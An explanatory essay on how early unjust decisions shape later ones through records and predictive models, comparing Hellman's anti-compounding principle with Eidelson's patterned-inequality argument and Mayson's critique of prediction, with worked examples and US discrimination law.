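# Compounding injustice and patterned inequality: how early negative decisions shape later ones

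## How an early refusal gets into later data

Employers, lenders and parole boards judge people largely by records of their past, and many of those records result from other people's decisions. A past salary reflects what an employer chose to pay, and a credit history depends partly on which banks agreed to lend. If one of those decisions was unjust, its effects can count against the person again when someone who had no part in the injustice, and may not know about it, makes a new decision. Here, an *early decision* is one that affects the information used to make a *later decision* about the same person or group.

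The American legal scholars Deborah Hellman and Benjamin Eidelson give different accounts of what is troubling when early negative decisions shape later ones. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), Hellman argues that a later decision-maker who holds the effects of an injustice against its victim compounds that injustice, and so has a moral reason not to do it. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Eidelson argues that the main trouble is a future effect of such decisions, which is that they keep inequality aligned with race, sex and similar traits. Both accounts assume that early decisions affect later ones. This can happen in more than one way, and what anyone can do about it depends on how it happens.

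### A constructed case

Suppose Ruth processes claims at an insurance company. She handles as many claims as her male colleagues and makes as few mistakes, so she deserves a rating of 4 out of 5. Her manager thinks less of women's work, so he gives her a 2 and refuses to promote her to team leader. She still earns 30,000 a year instead of the 40,000 that team leaders earn. Two years later, she applies for a job at another company and for a home loan at a bank.

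The company and the bank each use a predictive model. To build one, an analyst gathers past cases with recorded outcomes, and a program uses patterns in those cases to form a rule for new ones. The past cases are the *training data*, and the outcome the model learns to predict is the *label*.

The company's training data cover 1,000 people it hired in earlier years. Each record has the person's last rating from the previous employer and a label showing whether the person did well in the first year. Of the 800 people who arrived with a 4 or a 5, 640 (80%) did well. Of the 200 who arrived with a lower rating, 80 (40%) did well. The company interviews anyone whose predicted chance of doing well is at least 60%. The bank has data on 10,000 past borrowers. Of the 4,000 who earned under 35,000, 480 (12%) defaulted, compared with 300 (5%) of the 6,000 who earned more. The bank lends when the predicted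 risk of default is below 10%. The 80%, 40%, 12% and 5% figures are *base rates*, the frequencies of an outcome within a group.

The company wants to know about ability and the bank about capacity to repay, but neither can observe these directly. Each therefore uses a *proxy*, a recorded trait that stands in for one that is harder to observe. Ruth's proxies are a rating of 2 and an income of 30,000. She gets neither the interview nor the loan, although nobody at either organisation is prejudiced against women.

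The manager's treatment of Ruth has affected these later decisions through her rating, which is false, and through her income, which is recorded accurately but reflects a real change that the treatment caused. It has also left a gap in the data, because nobody will ever see how she would have done as a team leader.

### False records and true ones

Hellman distinguishes two ways that injustice gets into data, and the rating and the income are examples of one each. *Accuracy-affecting injustice*, as she calls it, makes the data wrong. Her examples include managers who underrate women and minority employees, and arrest figures from places where the police watch some groups more closely than others. *Nonaccuracy-affecting injustice* changes people's lives, and accurate data then reflect the change. If employers' discrimination has pushed African Americans disproportionately into low-wage jobs,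 an accurate table of earnings will show the effects of that discrimination.

Better measurement closes the gap between a record and the fact it describes. It can do nothing where the injustice altered the fact. Suppose an auditor compares Ruth's rating with her claims file and corrects it to a 4:

| | Records as they stand | Rating corrected | Fair rating and promotion from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
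| Company: chance that Ruth does well | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Bank: risk that Ruth defaults | 12% | 12% | 5% |

The correction gets Ruth her interview but doesn't help her get the loan. The bank could ask for payslips, tax returns and two years of statements, and they would all show that she earns 30,000. Someone who earns 30,000 does have less to repay a loan with than someone who earns 40,000, so the bank is not mistaken about her finances.

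However, a figure that is accurate for one purpose can be misleading when used for another. If the new company asked about Ruth's salary and took 30,000 as a sign of middling ability, it would draw a false conclusion from a correct number. Better measurement would help in that case, since the company could test her skills instead of inferring them from her pay.

Dropping income and letting a program look for other predictors may not help either. Hellman considers a lender whose program finds credit history, health and marital status, all of which earlier discrimination at work may also have affected. Earning ten thousand a year less would affect Ruth's savings, how promptly she pays her rent and perhaps where she lives. Hellman expects predictors free of past injustice to be hard to find, but she does not conclude that lenders should give up the search, which may open credit to people whom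 older methods left out.

False records do more harm when they serve as labels. In the constructed case, the false rating harms only Ruth. Suppose instead that the insurer trains a hiring model on its own staff, with managers' ratings as the measure of success. Of its 100 women and 100 men, 60 in each group do good work, but managers rate 15 of those 60 women as poor. The labels now show success rates of 45% for women and 60% for men. A model fitted to them will tend to score women lower, including applicants these managers have never met. Testing the model on new cases will not expose the fault if the same managers rate those cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes errors of this kind as skewed. Measurement error is everywhere, but here it is larger for women than for men.

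Hellman expects accuracy-affecting injustice to decline as people collect data more carefully, and gives this as a reason to look at the other kind, which scholars have studied less. Her expectation is reasonable for Ruth's rating, because the claims file provides an independent check, but less so where no such check exists, as with crime.

### The outcome nobody sees

The third route is through results that are never recorded. The insurer has performance figures only for the team leaders it appointed. If the manager never promotes women, its files contain no woman's results in that post, so they cannot show that he was wrong. Similarly, once the bank has refused Ruth's loan, it will never find out whether she would have repaid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an innocent example: a law school cannot tell who has a talent for law until the students have arrived. Researchers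 call this problem *selective labels*. An auditor cannot fix it by correcting the records, because they contain no results for the people who were refused.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law sorts such cases by what the decision-maker did. Discrimination is *direct* when someone treats a person worse because of a trait such as sex or race, as Ruth's manager did. It is *indirect* when someone uses a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. American lawyers call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, one part of the test for indirect discrimination is whether the rule puts people who share the protected trait "at a particular disadvantage" compared with those who do not.

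One woman's refusal is therefore not enough to make the bank's rule suspect. But suppose the rule shuts out 50% of the women who apply, because they earn under 35,000, and only 30% of the men. The question is then whether the bank can justify the rule. The bank will cite its default rates of 12% and 5% to show that income predicts repayment. That is true, even though an earlier injustice lowered some of those incomes. The company that relied on ratings has a weaker defence, at least if someone shows that the ratings understate women's work.

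U.S. law now treats the two refusals differently. For employment, the federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. According to the *National Law Review*, once a claimant identifies a practice that causes a disparity, Title VII requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) interpreted the employer's burden as much lighter, requiring the employer to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. That opinion affects federal enforcement but does not change the statute.

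The change goes further for credit. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability at all (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). If the rule stands, a borrower in Ruth's position has no claim of indirect discrimination under that act, however large the disparity.

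### Mayson on prediction

Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) argues that the problem comes from prediction itself, so a loan officer who talked to Ruth could repeat it just as a model does. The paper is about risk assessment in criminal justice, where officials estimate how likely a person is to offend again, but its reasoning applies to any prediction. Anyone making a prediction looks for traits that accompanied an event in the past and assumes they will accompany it again unless something intervenes. If the event appears more often in the past data for one group than for another, an accurate method will predict it more often for that group. A judge who relies on experience does the same thing with less data and less precision. Mayson compares all prediction to a mirror, which is clear when an algorithm predicts and cloudy when a judge does.

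On this argument, the choice of what to predict matters more than the choice of inputs. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so most risk-assessment tools predict arrest, although they are said to predict crime. Arrest is a poor measure of crime. Mayson cites FBI figures showing that police cleared by arrest only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences in 2017. She also calculates that the arrest rate for black Americans that year was at least twice that for white Americans in every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness.

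Such a gap has two possible explanations, and both may apply. The police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, as has happened with marijuana, which black and white Americans use at about the same rate. Or the groups may differ in how often they commit a given offence, which Mayson attributes to segregation and the denial of resources and opportunity, not to any innate tendency. These explanations are close to Hellman's distinction between inaccurate data and accurate data about an unjust world, but Mayson is more doubtful about correcting the data. Ruth's auditor had a claims file to consult, whereas an analyst correcting arrest data would need to know the true rates of offending, and generally does not. Adjusting the data without that knowledge replaces one distortion with another. Mayson concludes that officials have no basis for predicting serious crime where they cannot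 obtain data that fairly represent it.

Where the difference in base rates is real, equalising the predictions makes them less accurate. Mayson reports that the criminologist Richard Berk adjusted juvenile justice data so that a model would predict arrest for violence equally often for black and white youths. The model then missed 92% of the violent-crime rearrests of white juveniles and 98% of those of black juveniles. Because most violent crime takes place within racial groups and the base rate was higher among the black juveniles, Mayson argues that black people would disproportionately be the victims of the missed crimes. This is a single exercise with an especially strict standard of equality, and milder adjustments may miss fewer rearrests.

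Mayson's conclusion applies only where the predicted event is unequally distributed in the data, so predicting a different event can produce a different result. It also leaves open how to act on the prediction, and Mayson would have officials respond to high risk with support instead of detention wherever possible. Unlike a mirror, a refusal can change the circumstances of the person it concerns. Without the loan, Ruth keeps renting and builds no equity, and the next lender will see that. Hellman thinks large datasets and machine learning change the degree of the problem but not its kind, since people have always judged one another on such records, though more decisions now draw on more of them.

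Finding out how often an early refusal gets into later data requires different evidence from judging whether it is wrong when it does. Arguments from cases can be used to test a moral principle, but not to estimate how common the cases are. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, which may not hold anywhere. Natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary cut-off gives similar people different early decisions, can isolate what a decision caused. Records of systems in use show what happened in a particular place, usually with several causes mixed together.

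## Hellman's argument that compounding an injustice is wrong

Hellman's argument began with a court case about promotions at a paper mill. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she looked for a moral principle behind the judges' reasoning. She applied that principle to sex discrimination in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (2020) and to prediction in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024).

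### The paper mill

The case is *Local 189, United Papermakers and Paperworkers v. United States*, a suit by the U.S. government that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1969. The mill, in Bogalusa, Louisiana, employed about 950 white and 250 black workers. Its owner, Crown Zellerbach, arranged jobs in ladders, where experience in one job served as training for the next. Until May 1964 it reserved some ladders for white workers and others for black workers. With very few exceptions, the lowest white job paid more than the highest black job. A vacancy went to the worker who had spent the longest in the job just below it, a rule called job seniority.

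In January 1966, six months after Title VII took effect for the company, Crown Zellerbach merged the ladders, mostly by placing the black ladders below the white ones. It continued to base promotions on job seniority. Suppose that in 1967 two men hold the same job in a formerly white ladder. The white man joined the mill in 1960 and reached this job in 1963. The black man joined in 1950 but could not enter the ladder until the mid-1960s, so he has one year in the job. The next promotion goes to the white man, although the black man has worked at the mill ten years longer.

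The company and the white union argued that the rule was now neutral, and that its effect on black workers was left over from discrimination that had ended. The judges held that an employer whose system "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present" is still discriminating, except to the extent that safety and efficiency require the system. They upheld an order to count total years at the mill instead whenever the bidders included a black worker who had joined before 1966. No white worker had to give up a current job, and everyone still had to move up one job at a time and be able to do the work.

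The judges did not require employers to make up for every past wrong. They noted that a company could still require its secretaries to know how to type, even though segregated schools had denied many black people skills that white people learned. The difference was business necessity, since a secretary has to type but the mill could run safely and efficiently without job seniority.

The decision no longer governs seniority systems like this one, because the Supreme Court held in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even when they perpetuate discrimination from before the act. But Hellman is interested in the moral idea and takes it further than the judges did. Crown Zellerbach was carrying forward its own discrimination, while Hellman argues that people also have a reason not to carry forward injustices in which they had no part.

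### The two elements of compounding

People may have duties to build fairer institutions and to compensate the victims of injustices they caused or profited from. Hellman sets these duties aside and argues that someone who has met them should still take into account that the person they are dealing with is a victim of injustice.

In Hellman's sense, an act compounds an injustice if it makes the harm of an earlier injustice worse or more lasting (the *amplifying element*) and the actor's reason for it is that injustice or one of its effects (the *mixing element*). The word fits both elements because the verb *compound* means to make something bad worse and the noun means a mixture. Under Hellman's *anti-compounding principle*, if an act would compound an injustice, that is a reason against the act, though other reasons can outweigh it.

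Hellman's main example is Amy, whose partner has abused her and who now wants life insurance. Women whose partners have abused them are more likely than other women to die in the coming year. Suppose the annual risk is 2 in 1,000 for them and 1 in 1,000 for most women of Amy's age. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the accurate price for $100,000 of cover is $200 a year for Amy and $100 for most women.

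The insurer has made no mistake about Amy, but the abuse that injured her now also costs her an extra $100 a year. The insurer is involved in the injustice in a way that a bystander is not, because it charges Amy more for being a victim of abuse. She cannot avoid the charge by leaving her partner, since women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. Hellman's brief explanation of the wrong is that the insurer did not put Amy in this situation but does decide how to respond, and its decision makes her situation worse.

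Without the mixing element, the principle would cover anyone whose actions happened to leave a victim worse off. Eidelson recounts a case from the 2018 paper that shows what the element excludes. A woman opens a shop down the street from a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. Her shop takes customers from the competitor, adding to the harm from the robbery. She has compounded the injustice if she opened then because the robbery had left her competitor weak, but not if she chose the street for its low rents. The competitor loses the same customers either way, and Eidelson doubts that the newcomer's reason creates a separate wrong.

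### From the injustice to its effects

Compounding would be rare if it required the actor to use the fact that someone was a victim, as Amy's insurer does. Hellman's next case extends the idea to actors who don't use that fact. Aliyah lacks skills that many employers want because she went to a bad school in a poor neighbourhood, and the school was bad because the state distributed money unjustly. An employer turns her down for lacking those skills, without knowing or caring why she lacks them.

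Hellman thinks the employer bears some responsibility for what happens to Aliyah, though less than the state. The employer chose which skills to ask for and how much weight to give each one, in a society where some people have poor skills because of injustice. This is why her definition covers the effects of an injustice as well as the injustice itself. Aliyah's case also involves a different kind of wrong from Amy's. Assault would be wrong however anyone else was treated, whereas the main complaint about Aliyah's school is that other children got more. Hellman holds that people can compound both kinds of wrong.

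Aliyah's position is much like that of the would-be secretaries in the mill case, but Hellman's view differs from the judges'. They held that an employer may simply require typing. Hellman thinks the employer has a reason not to hold the missing skill against her, though the needs of the job may outweigh that reason. The difference would matter if a new employee could learn the skill in two weeks, because the employer would then have only a weak reason to insist on it.

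The third case is about the lender that replaced income with credit history, health and marital status. Its applicant, Darnell, has a black-sounding name. Because of it, employers call him for fewer interviews, and those who do meet him rate him below equally qualified white applicants, so he earns less than he otherwise would. Low pay or predatory lenders may have damaged his credit history. Hellman cites research that links the stress of discrimination to poor health, and low earnings to a lower chance of marriage. She thinks that in practice lenders would be more likely to use rent and utility payments, education or occupation, but discrimination may have affected those too.

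Swapping proxies often fails because the lender's program is built only to predict repayment, so it selects whatever tracks people's ability to repay. Where discrimination has reduced that ability, the best predictors will tend to be traits that discrimination has also affected. Hellman therefore wants lenders to have the program search explicitly for predictors that work and also reduce the disparity between groups. If some of these predict as well as the original ones, the lender loses no accuracy by using them. If accuracy falls a long way, she takes this as evidence that the original model risked compounding a good deal of injustice. The evidence is not conclusive, because groups may also differ for other reasons, and reducing the disparity would then lower accuracy for those reasons too.

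Darnell's case also raises a question about how far the definition reaches. Hellman writes of an injustice's immediate or direct effects, but the discrimination lowered Darnell's pay, and lower pay made marriage less likely, so his marital status is at least two steps away from the injustice. She does not say how many steps are too many. If the definition allowed many steps, it would cover almost everything about Darnell that a lender could record.

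In the last of the four cases, Charles is in prison and hopes for early release. An adult abused him when he was a child, and partly as a result he is prone to violent outbursts. Suppose the state releases prisoners whose predicted risk of reoffending is below 20%. A model that ignores childhood abuse puts Charles at 15%, and a more accurate model that includes it puts him at 25%. If the state uses the second model, he stays in prison because someone abused him.

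The case has the same structure as Amy's, but here acting differently puts other people at risk. If the state ignores the abuse, it will release Charles and others like him, and about 25 in every 100 of them will reoffend. Hellman thinks the state has a strong reason to leave childhood abuse out of its model. She also accepts that the people Charles might harm matter, and she does not claim the state must release him.

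### Injustice or misfortune

Hellman uses these cases to prompt an intuition, and she acknowledges that they only begin a philosophical defence. She also cites research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat on American policymakers who had to decide whether car insurers could use credit scores to set prices. Credit scores do predict claims, but the policymakers wanted to know why. Some accepted the practice because they thought that people who are careless with money also drive carelessly. It seemed wrong to others, who thought that poverty lowers people's credit scores and also leads them to claim for small losses that richer drivers would pay for themselves.

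Kiviat's research supports the view that people care about more than accuracy. It gives less support to the idea that injustice is what troubles them. The policymakers' second explanation covers people who are poor because of discrimination, but it also covers people who are poor because of an illness that was nobody's fault.

Hellman raises this difficulty herself with the case of Brett, whose father and older brother are both in prison. Brett commits a crime at 18 and later comes up for parole, and the data suggest that people with criminals in the family are more likely to reoffend. Hellman treats his background as a *misfortune*, a harm that does not result from anyone wronging him. Many people would still hesitate to keep him in prison because of his relatives. She says there may be a reason to avoid compounding misfortune too, but she limits her claim to injustice because she is more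 confident about it.

That answer is consistent, but she needs to say more. If Brett's case is as troubling as Charles's, the child abuse in Charles's case may matter because it was terrible for him, not because it was a wrong. A clearer example would make the comparison more informative, because a father who exposes his son to crime has arguably wronged him, and some of the sympathy for Brett may therefore be a response to injustice.

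### Direct and indirect forms

To apply the principle to prediction, Hellman distinguishes the *target* (T), the trait a decision-maker wants to predict, from the proxy (P) used to predict it. In the direct form of compounding, P correlates with T because of an earlier injustice. In the indirect form, a protected trait such as race or sex correlates with P because of an earlier injustice.

The bank that refused Ruth can illustrate both. Its default rates are 12% for incomes under 35,000 and 5% for higher ones. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply and, as before, 50 of the women and 30 of the men earn under 35,000. Suppose also that discrimination at work explains the whole gap, so that without it only 30 of the women would earn under 35,000.

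If the bank knows only each applicant's sex, it can calculate an expected default rate for each group:

- women: (50 × 12% + 50 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 8.5%
- men: (30 × 12% + 70 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 7.1%

Without the discrimination, both figures would be 7.1% and sex would not predict default. A bank that charged women more interest because sex predicts default would compound the injustice directly, with sex as P and default as T. American law forbids this, and Hellman offers her principle as one justification for the ban.

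If the bank instead refuses everyone who earns under 35,000, it turns away 50 women and 30 men. The injustice lies in how so many women came to have low incomes, not in the link between P and T, since low income would predict default even in a just world. Without that injustice, the bank would have refused 20 fewer women.

The bank cannot tell which 20. This is one version of a worry Hellman discusses, that decision-makers rarely know whether injustice caused a correlation. She answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against an act is stronger the more likely the act is to compound an injustice. In the example, there is a 40% chance (20 out of 50) that refusing a particular low-paid woman compounds an injustice. That gives the bank a reason to lend to her, though a weaker one than a 90% chance would.

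Hellman accepts that lawmakers may want more certainty than this, but she thinks there is good evidence that injustice helps cause the correlations between sex or race and traits such as income. How much it contributes depends on what counts as injustice. If only unequal pay for the same work counts, fewer than 20 of the refused women may be victims. Hellman would also count the pressures that steer women into badly paid fields, which would raise the number.

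The direct form also has trouble with a bank that charges all women more interest, because the 50 with higher incomes would pay more too, and some of them may never have suffered discrimination. One of Hellman's replies, in the 2020 article, is that every woman is at risk of having suffered the injustice that produced the correlation. Another is that the principle could be part of a duty to make sure society is fairly structured. She credits that suggestion to Eidelson, and it would bring her account closer to his, because the principle would no longer concern only what someone had done to a particular woman.

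### How much the reason weighs

Hellman does not say exactly how strong the reason is, but her examples give some idea. Suppose that people who have suffered domestic abuse are more likely to become abusive. A woman whose partner abuses her learns that he was once a victim himself. Leaving him would add to the harm he suffered, and his past is a cause of the behaviour that makes her want to leave. Hellman is clear that the woman need not stay, but his history still has some weight and might be a reason to give him time to get help.

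Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending the principle may matter only at the margin. If an employer wants a test score of 70, the principle might help Aliyah if she scored 68, but probably not if she scored 40. Hellman thinks the principle is still worth having because it explains why many people believe that employers and universities should prefer a slightly less qualified applicant from a historically disadvantaged group. But it would not help the people injustice has harmed most, whose scores may be far below the cutoff.

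Amy's case is the one where Hellman is sure that the reason against compounding injustice prevails, and the cost of treating Amy better is small if many people share it. Suppose 10,000 women buy the $100,000 policy and partners have abused 500 of them. The insurer expects to pay out 9,500 × $100 plus 500 × $200, or $1,050,000 a year. It can cover this by charging every woman $105. Amy and the other abused women then save $95 each, and the rest pay $5 more each.

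An insurer that does this alone, however, risks losing money. Its rivals still charge most women $100, so those women have a reason to leave. If they all did, the insurer would collect $52,500 from the 500 who stayed and could expect to pay out $100,000. Hellman does not think morality requires an insurer to go bankrupt, so she proposes a law forbidding all insurers to base prices on domestic abuse. Insurers could then do the right thing without losing customers for it.

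Hellman cites a count by Emily Wilson, who found in 2015 that 42 American states prohibited at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. These laws may still allow other kinds. For example, a law against refusing to cover victims need not stop an insurer from charging them more.

The popularity of these laws suggests that many people share Hellman's judgement about Amy, but it is weaker evidence for her explanation. Legislators could also have worried that women would hide their injuries from doctors and the police if reporting abuse made insurance more expensive, or simply wanted to spare people who were already suffering.

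### What the principle can justify in discrimination law

Hellman argues that the principle helps justify the law's rules against both direct and indirect discrimination. The fit is clearest for indirect discrimination, because Title VII's business-necessity defence has the same structure as the principle. A disparate impact counts against a practice, but a strong enough reason can still justify the practice. Hellman sees this as a way to weed out practices that compound injustice for no good purpose.

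For direct discrimination, her leading example is *Reed v. Reed* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of estates. In such cases, judges often ask how well sex predicts the trait the law is concerned with. In Idaho at that time, sex probably predicted financial experience quite well. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon pointed out the problem that a law like this would pass the test more easily in a more sexist society, because even fewer women there would have learned about money and sex would be a better predictor.

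Hellman thinks judges should ask why sex predicts the trait. Women in Idaho lacked financial experience because others had kept them out of the relevant education and work. Denying them the chance to administer an estate for that reason would add to the original exclusion. She gives a similar explanation of *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). The armed forces automatically gave married men an allowance for a dependent spouse but required married women to prove that their husbands depended on them. Wives were more often dependent than husbands, largely because of barriers to women's employment.

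Judges would then ask whether using sex makes the injustice worse. This second question explains why the Virginia Military Institute may not exclude women but may set them different fitness standards. Injustice is probably not the main reason that men can do more chin-ups. Even if it were, a separate standard would not make the injustice worse, because it lets more women in.

The same question complicates the use of sex in predicting crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and allowed judges to use it with some limits. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so a program that uses sex as a predictor will generally give women lower scores. COMPAS instead compared each woman with other women, which can make a woman look dangerous even if her risk is low compared with the whole population. Hellman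 is unsure whether injustice explains the difference in crime between the sexes. If it does, she thinks comparing women with other women is more likely to compound that injustice than using sex as a predictor.

Some of the law does not fit the principle. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs. The military had largely excluded women, so the rule also kept them out of good civilian jobs. This is a clear case of compounding, but the Court accepted the rule because the state had not adopted it to harm women. Hellman concludes that the Court should change its approach to such cases. That may be right as a proposal for reform, but decisions that conflict with the principle should still count against it to some degree, which limits how much support she can draw from cases like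 *Reed* that fit it.

In other cases the law protects people whom the principle does not cover. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court recognised a claim that a minimum height for prison guards indirectly discriminated against women. The rule excluded far more women than men, but women's shorter average height is not the result of injustice, so there was no earlier injustice for the rule to compound. Hellman accepts that not all indirect discrimination compounds injustice. Eidelson, who gives *Dothard* as an example, thinks the ruling makes better sense as a way to stop good jobs from going mostly to men.

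## Eidelson's argument from patterned inequality

An employer who could foresee how everyone would perform might hire exactly the people who would do the job best, and most of them might be white men. No rejected candidate could say that the employer had misjudged them, but Eidelson thinks there would still be a serious objection to the result. He argues that inequality along lines such as race or sex does harm beyond the harm that inequality does in general, and that where such inequality already exists, accurate selection on merit reproduces it.

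*Merit* here means the attributes that serve the purpose of a job, a loan or a place. An applicant with high merit for a loan is one who will repay it, whatever their worth as a person.

*Patterned inequality* is inequality in status, resources and opportunities between *socially salient groups*, which are groups whose membership shapes how people treat one another across many areas of life. The political theorist Iris Marion Young had already used the phrase in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). Young thought that showing an inequality to be unjust required both a pattern and a plausible account of how people's positions in social structures produced it, whereas Eidelson's argument requires only the pattern.

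The argument belongs to an older tradition in American law. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young discusses the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection concerns the status of groups, so a challenge to a state practice has to show how it harms a group's status. Writers in this tradition often speak of subordination or oppression. Eidelson avoids those words because they suggest an oppressor, whereas a pattern can exist without anyone having intended it.

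### Why the pattern does harm

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 500 in each of two visibly different groups, and 100 good jobs. If each group holds 50 of the jobs, there is inequality in the town, but it doesn't follow group lines. If one group holds 90 and the other 10, the town still has 100 people with good jobs and 900 without. But 18% of one group and 2% of the other have good jobs, so an observer can learn something about people's prospects from their group. Eidelson describes three ways this pattern makes matters worse.

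One way this happens is through self-confirming stereotypes. Employers can see a person's group more easily than their skills, so they have a reason to judge skills by group. If training is expensive and people in the worse-off group expect employers to assume they are unskilled anyway, fewer of them will train, and the assumption becomes more accurate. Economists have modelled this cycle formally, and nobody in it has to be prejudiced or irrational.

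Social isolation adds to the damage. Suppose each family in the town knows 50 adults. If the groups mix freely, every family can expect to know five people with good jobs. If families know only their own group, those in the better-off group can expect to know nine and those in the worse-off group just one. When someone in the worse-off group loses a good job, several families may therefore no longer know anyone who has one. Eidelson argues that housing and social networks connect the fates of Black Americans in this way, and that concentrated disadvantage is worse than the sum of the individual setbacks. Where legal work is scarce, for example, people have stronger reasons to turn to crime. Institutions also come to suit the people who usually fill them, which makes it harder for others to fit in.

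The last source of harm is stigma, in the sociologist Erving Goffman's sense of a trait that discredits a person in others' eyes. Observers interpret ambiguous evidence about a stigmatised group unfavourably. They also respond to its hardships with less sympathy, treating them as normal or as grounds for punishment. For example, Eidelson contrasts American reactions to crack cocaine in Black communities with those to opioids in white ones.

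He concludes that the pattern reduces equality of opportunity, makes people less likely to treat one another as equals and increases misery overall. He summarises these empirical claims from other scholars' work and does not test them himself. They apply more strongly to some groups than to others. Women are less isolated from men than Black Americans are from white Americans, and parents do not pass their sex on to all their children. Eidelson thinks stereotypes, people's responses to them and social attitudes still keep women in lower-status jobs in much the same way.

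### How accurate selection reproduces the pattern

The second step needs less evidence. People who have had worse opportunities will, on average, have fewer of the attributes that employers and lenders look for. Otherwise, their worse opportunities would hardly have disadvantaged them. Mayson similarly argues that prediction carries unequal base rates forward. An employer who selects accurately then gives most of the pay, experience and contacts to the group that already had more of them, which leaves that group's members better placed for the next selection.

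Eidelson argues that this explains parts of discrimination law that a concern for accuracy cannot. A ban on discrimination corrects many employers who are mistaken about the people they reject, but it also applies when sex or race does predict performance, or when integrating a workforce costs the employer money. In Eidelson's view, the bans on direct and indirect discrimination share an aim with voluntary affirmative action, because all three can put more members of worse-off groups into good positions than selection on merit alone would. That changes the pattern immediately, and may later weaken stereotypes, create friendships across groups and narrow gaps in wealth.

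He presents this as one important purpose of the rules, and he accepts that some Supreme Court justices would reject it.

### Whom the argument protects

In the constructed bank case, 50 women earned under 35,000, 20 of them because of discrimination at work. Hellman's principle applies only to those 20. Eidelson's argument gives a reason to lend to any of the 50, whatever the cause of her low income, because each loan would bring women's access to credit closer to men's.

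Eidelson accepts that his argument does not support legal protection for a man who earns 30,000 because a former employer unjustly dismissed him. Some people whom discrimination law leaves out are as badly off as those it protects, or have suffered equally serious wrongs, but helping them would not change the pattern. Ruth has legal protection because her prospects are tied to a wider social problem. Eidelson believes that discrimination can also wrong a person by showing disrespect, but he treats that as a separate objection.

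Eidelson's argument also does not depend on the history of the pattern. Centuries of oppression produced racial inequality in the United States, but he holds that the case for reducing it would be just as strong if the same inequalities and attitudes had arisen innocently. A court applying his argument would not have to work out how much of a correlation past injustice had caused. It could also answer Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that remedies based on race treat one race as a creditor and another as a debtor, because the argument does not rely on any debt.

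Eidelson judges a decision by its effects, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his concern as consequentialist. His own example is a bank whose cautious mortgage rule leads it to lend to very few Black applicants. Under a looser rule it would lend to more of them, but many might then default and lose their homes, leaving them worse off than if they had never borrowed. If the looser rule would, overall, set back the effort to reduce patterned inequality, his argument would support the stricter rule despite its greater disparity.

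Suppose, to use invented figures, that a looser rule produces 100 new loans to Black borrowers. Each borrower who keeps up the payments gains 20,000 in home equity, and each one who loses the home ends up 50,000 worse off. If 12 lose their homes, the group gains 1.16 million overall (88 × 20,000 − 12 × 50,000). If 40 do, it loses 800,000. The group breaks even if about 29 lose their homes. This calculation leaves out the effects on neighbours, children and lenders' stereotypes, all of which count in Eidelson's argument.

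A lender will seldom have good estimates of those effects. Hellman's principle requires knowing how a disadvantage came about, while Eidelson's requires predicting what a different rule would do. The same uncertainty affects his defence of discrimination law as a whole, which assumes that enforcing the law reduces the pattern. He acknowledges that integration does not always have the benefits its supporters expect, and cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's criticisms of it.

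### Treating people as individuals

An employer who acts on Eidelson's argument must consider applicants' race or sex, and a common objection is that this fails to treat them as individuals. Supreme Court justices have often said that the government must treat citizens as individuals and not "simply" as parts of a racial, religious, sexual or national class. Someone denied a job because the employer wanted a less unequal workforce might make the same complaint.

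Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), answers with an account of what treating someone as an individual involves. People matter as individuals because they are autonomous, not because they are physically separate from other things, as a rock also is. They can reflect on what they want, make choices and so partly shape their own lives. Respecting them therefore means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of those choices, and remembering that they may choose differently in future.

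A licensing body fails that test, without considering race at all, if it rejects a lawyer because of an old conviction and ignores clear evidence of rehabilitation. An employer who considers an applicant's race together with the rest of her record can pass it. The test requires decision-makers to consider certain information but gives them no reason to leave out other relevant information. Eidelson (2013) had likewise argued in *Treating People as Individuals* that the duty does not rule out generalising about people.

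Ignoring a person's group can even lead to a worse judgement of the individual. Suppose a graduate school treats mentorship by professors as a sign of initiative. Eidelson cites a field experiment in which professors were more likely to respond to white men who asked for guidance. The same number of mentors is then evidence of greater initiative in a woman or a Black man than in a white man. Someone who knew that Ruth's old company underrated women would also understand her rating of 2 better by taking her sex into account.

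Some group-conscious policies involve no judgement about individuals, and Eidelson sees nothing inherently disrespectful in them. For example, Seattle and Louisville considered race when assigning children to schools because they wanted the schools to be mixed, and this did not depend on assumptions about what any particular child was like. The Supreme Court struck down both plans in 2007.

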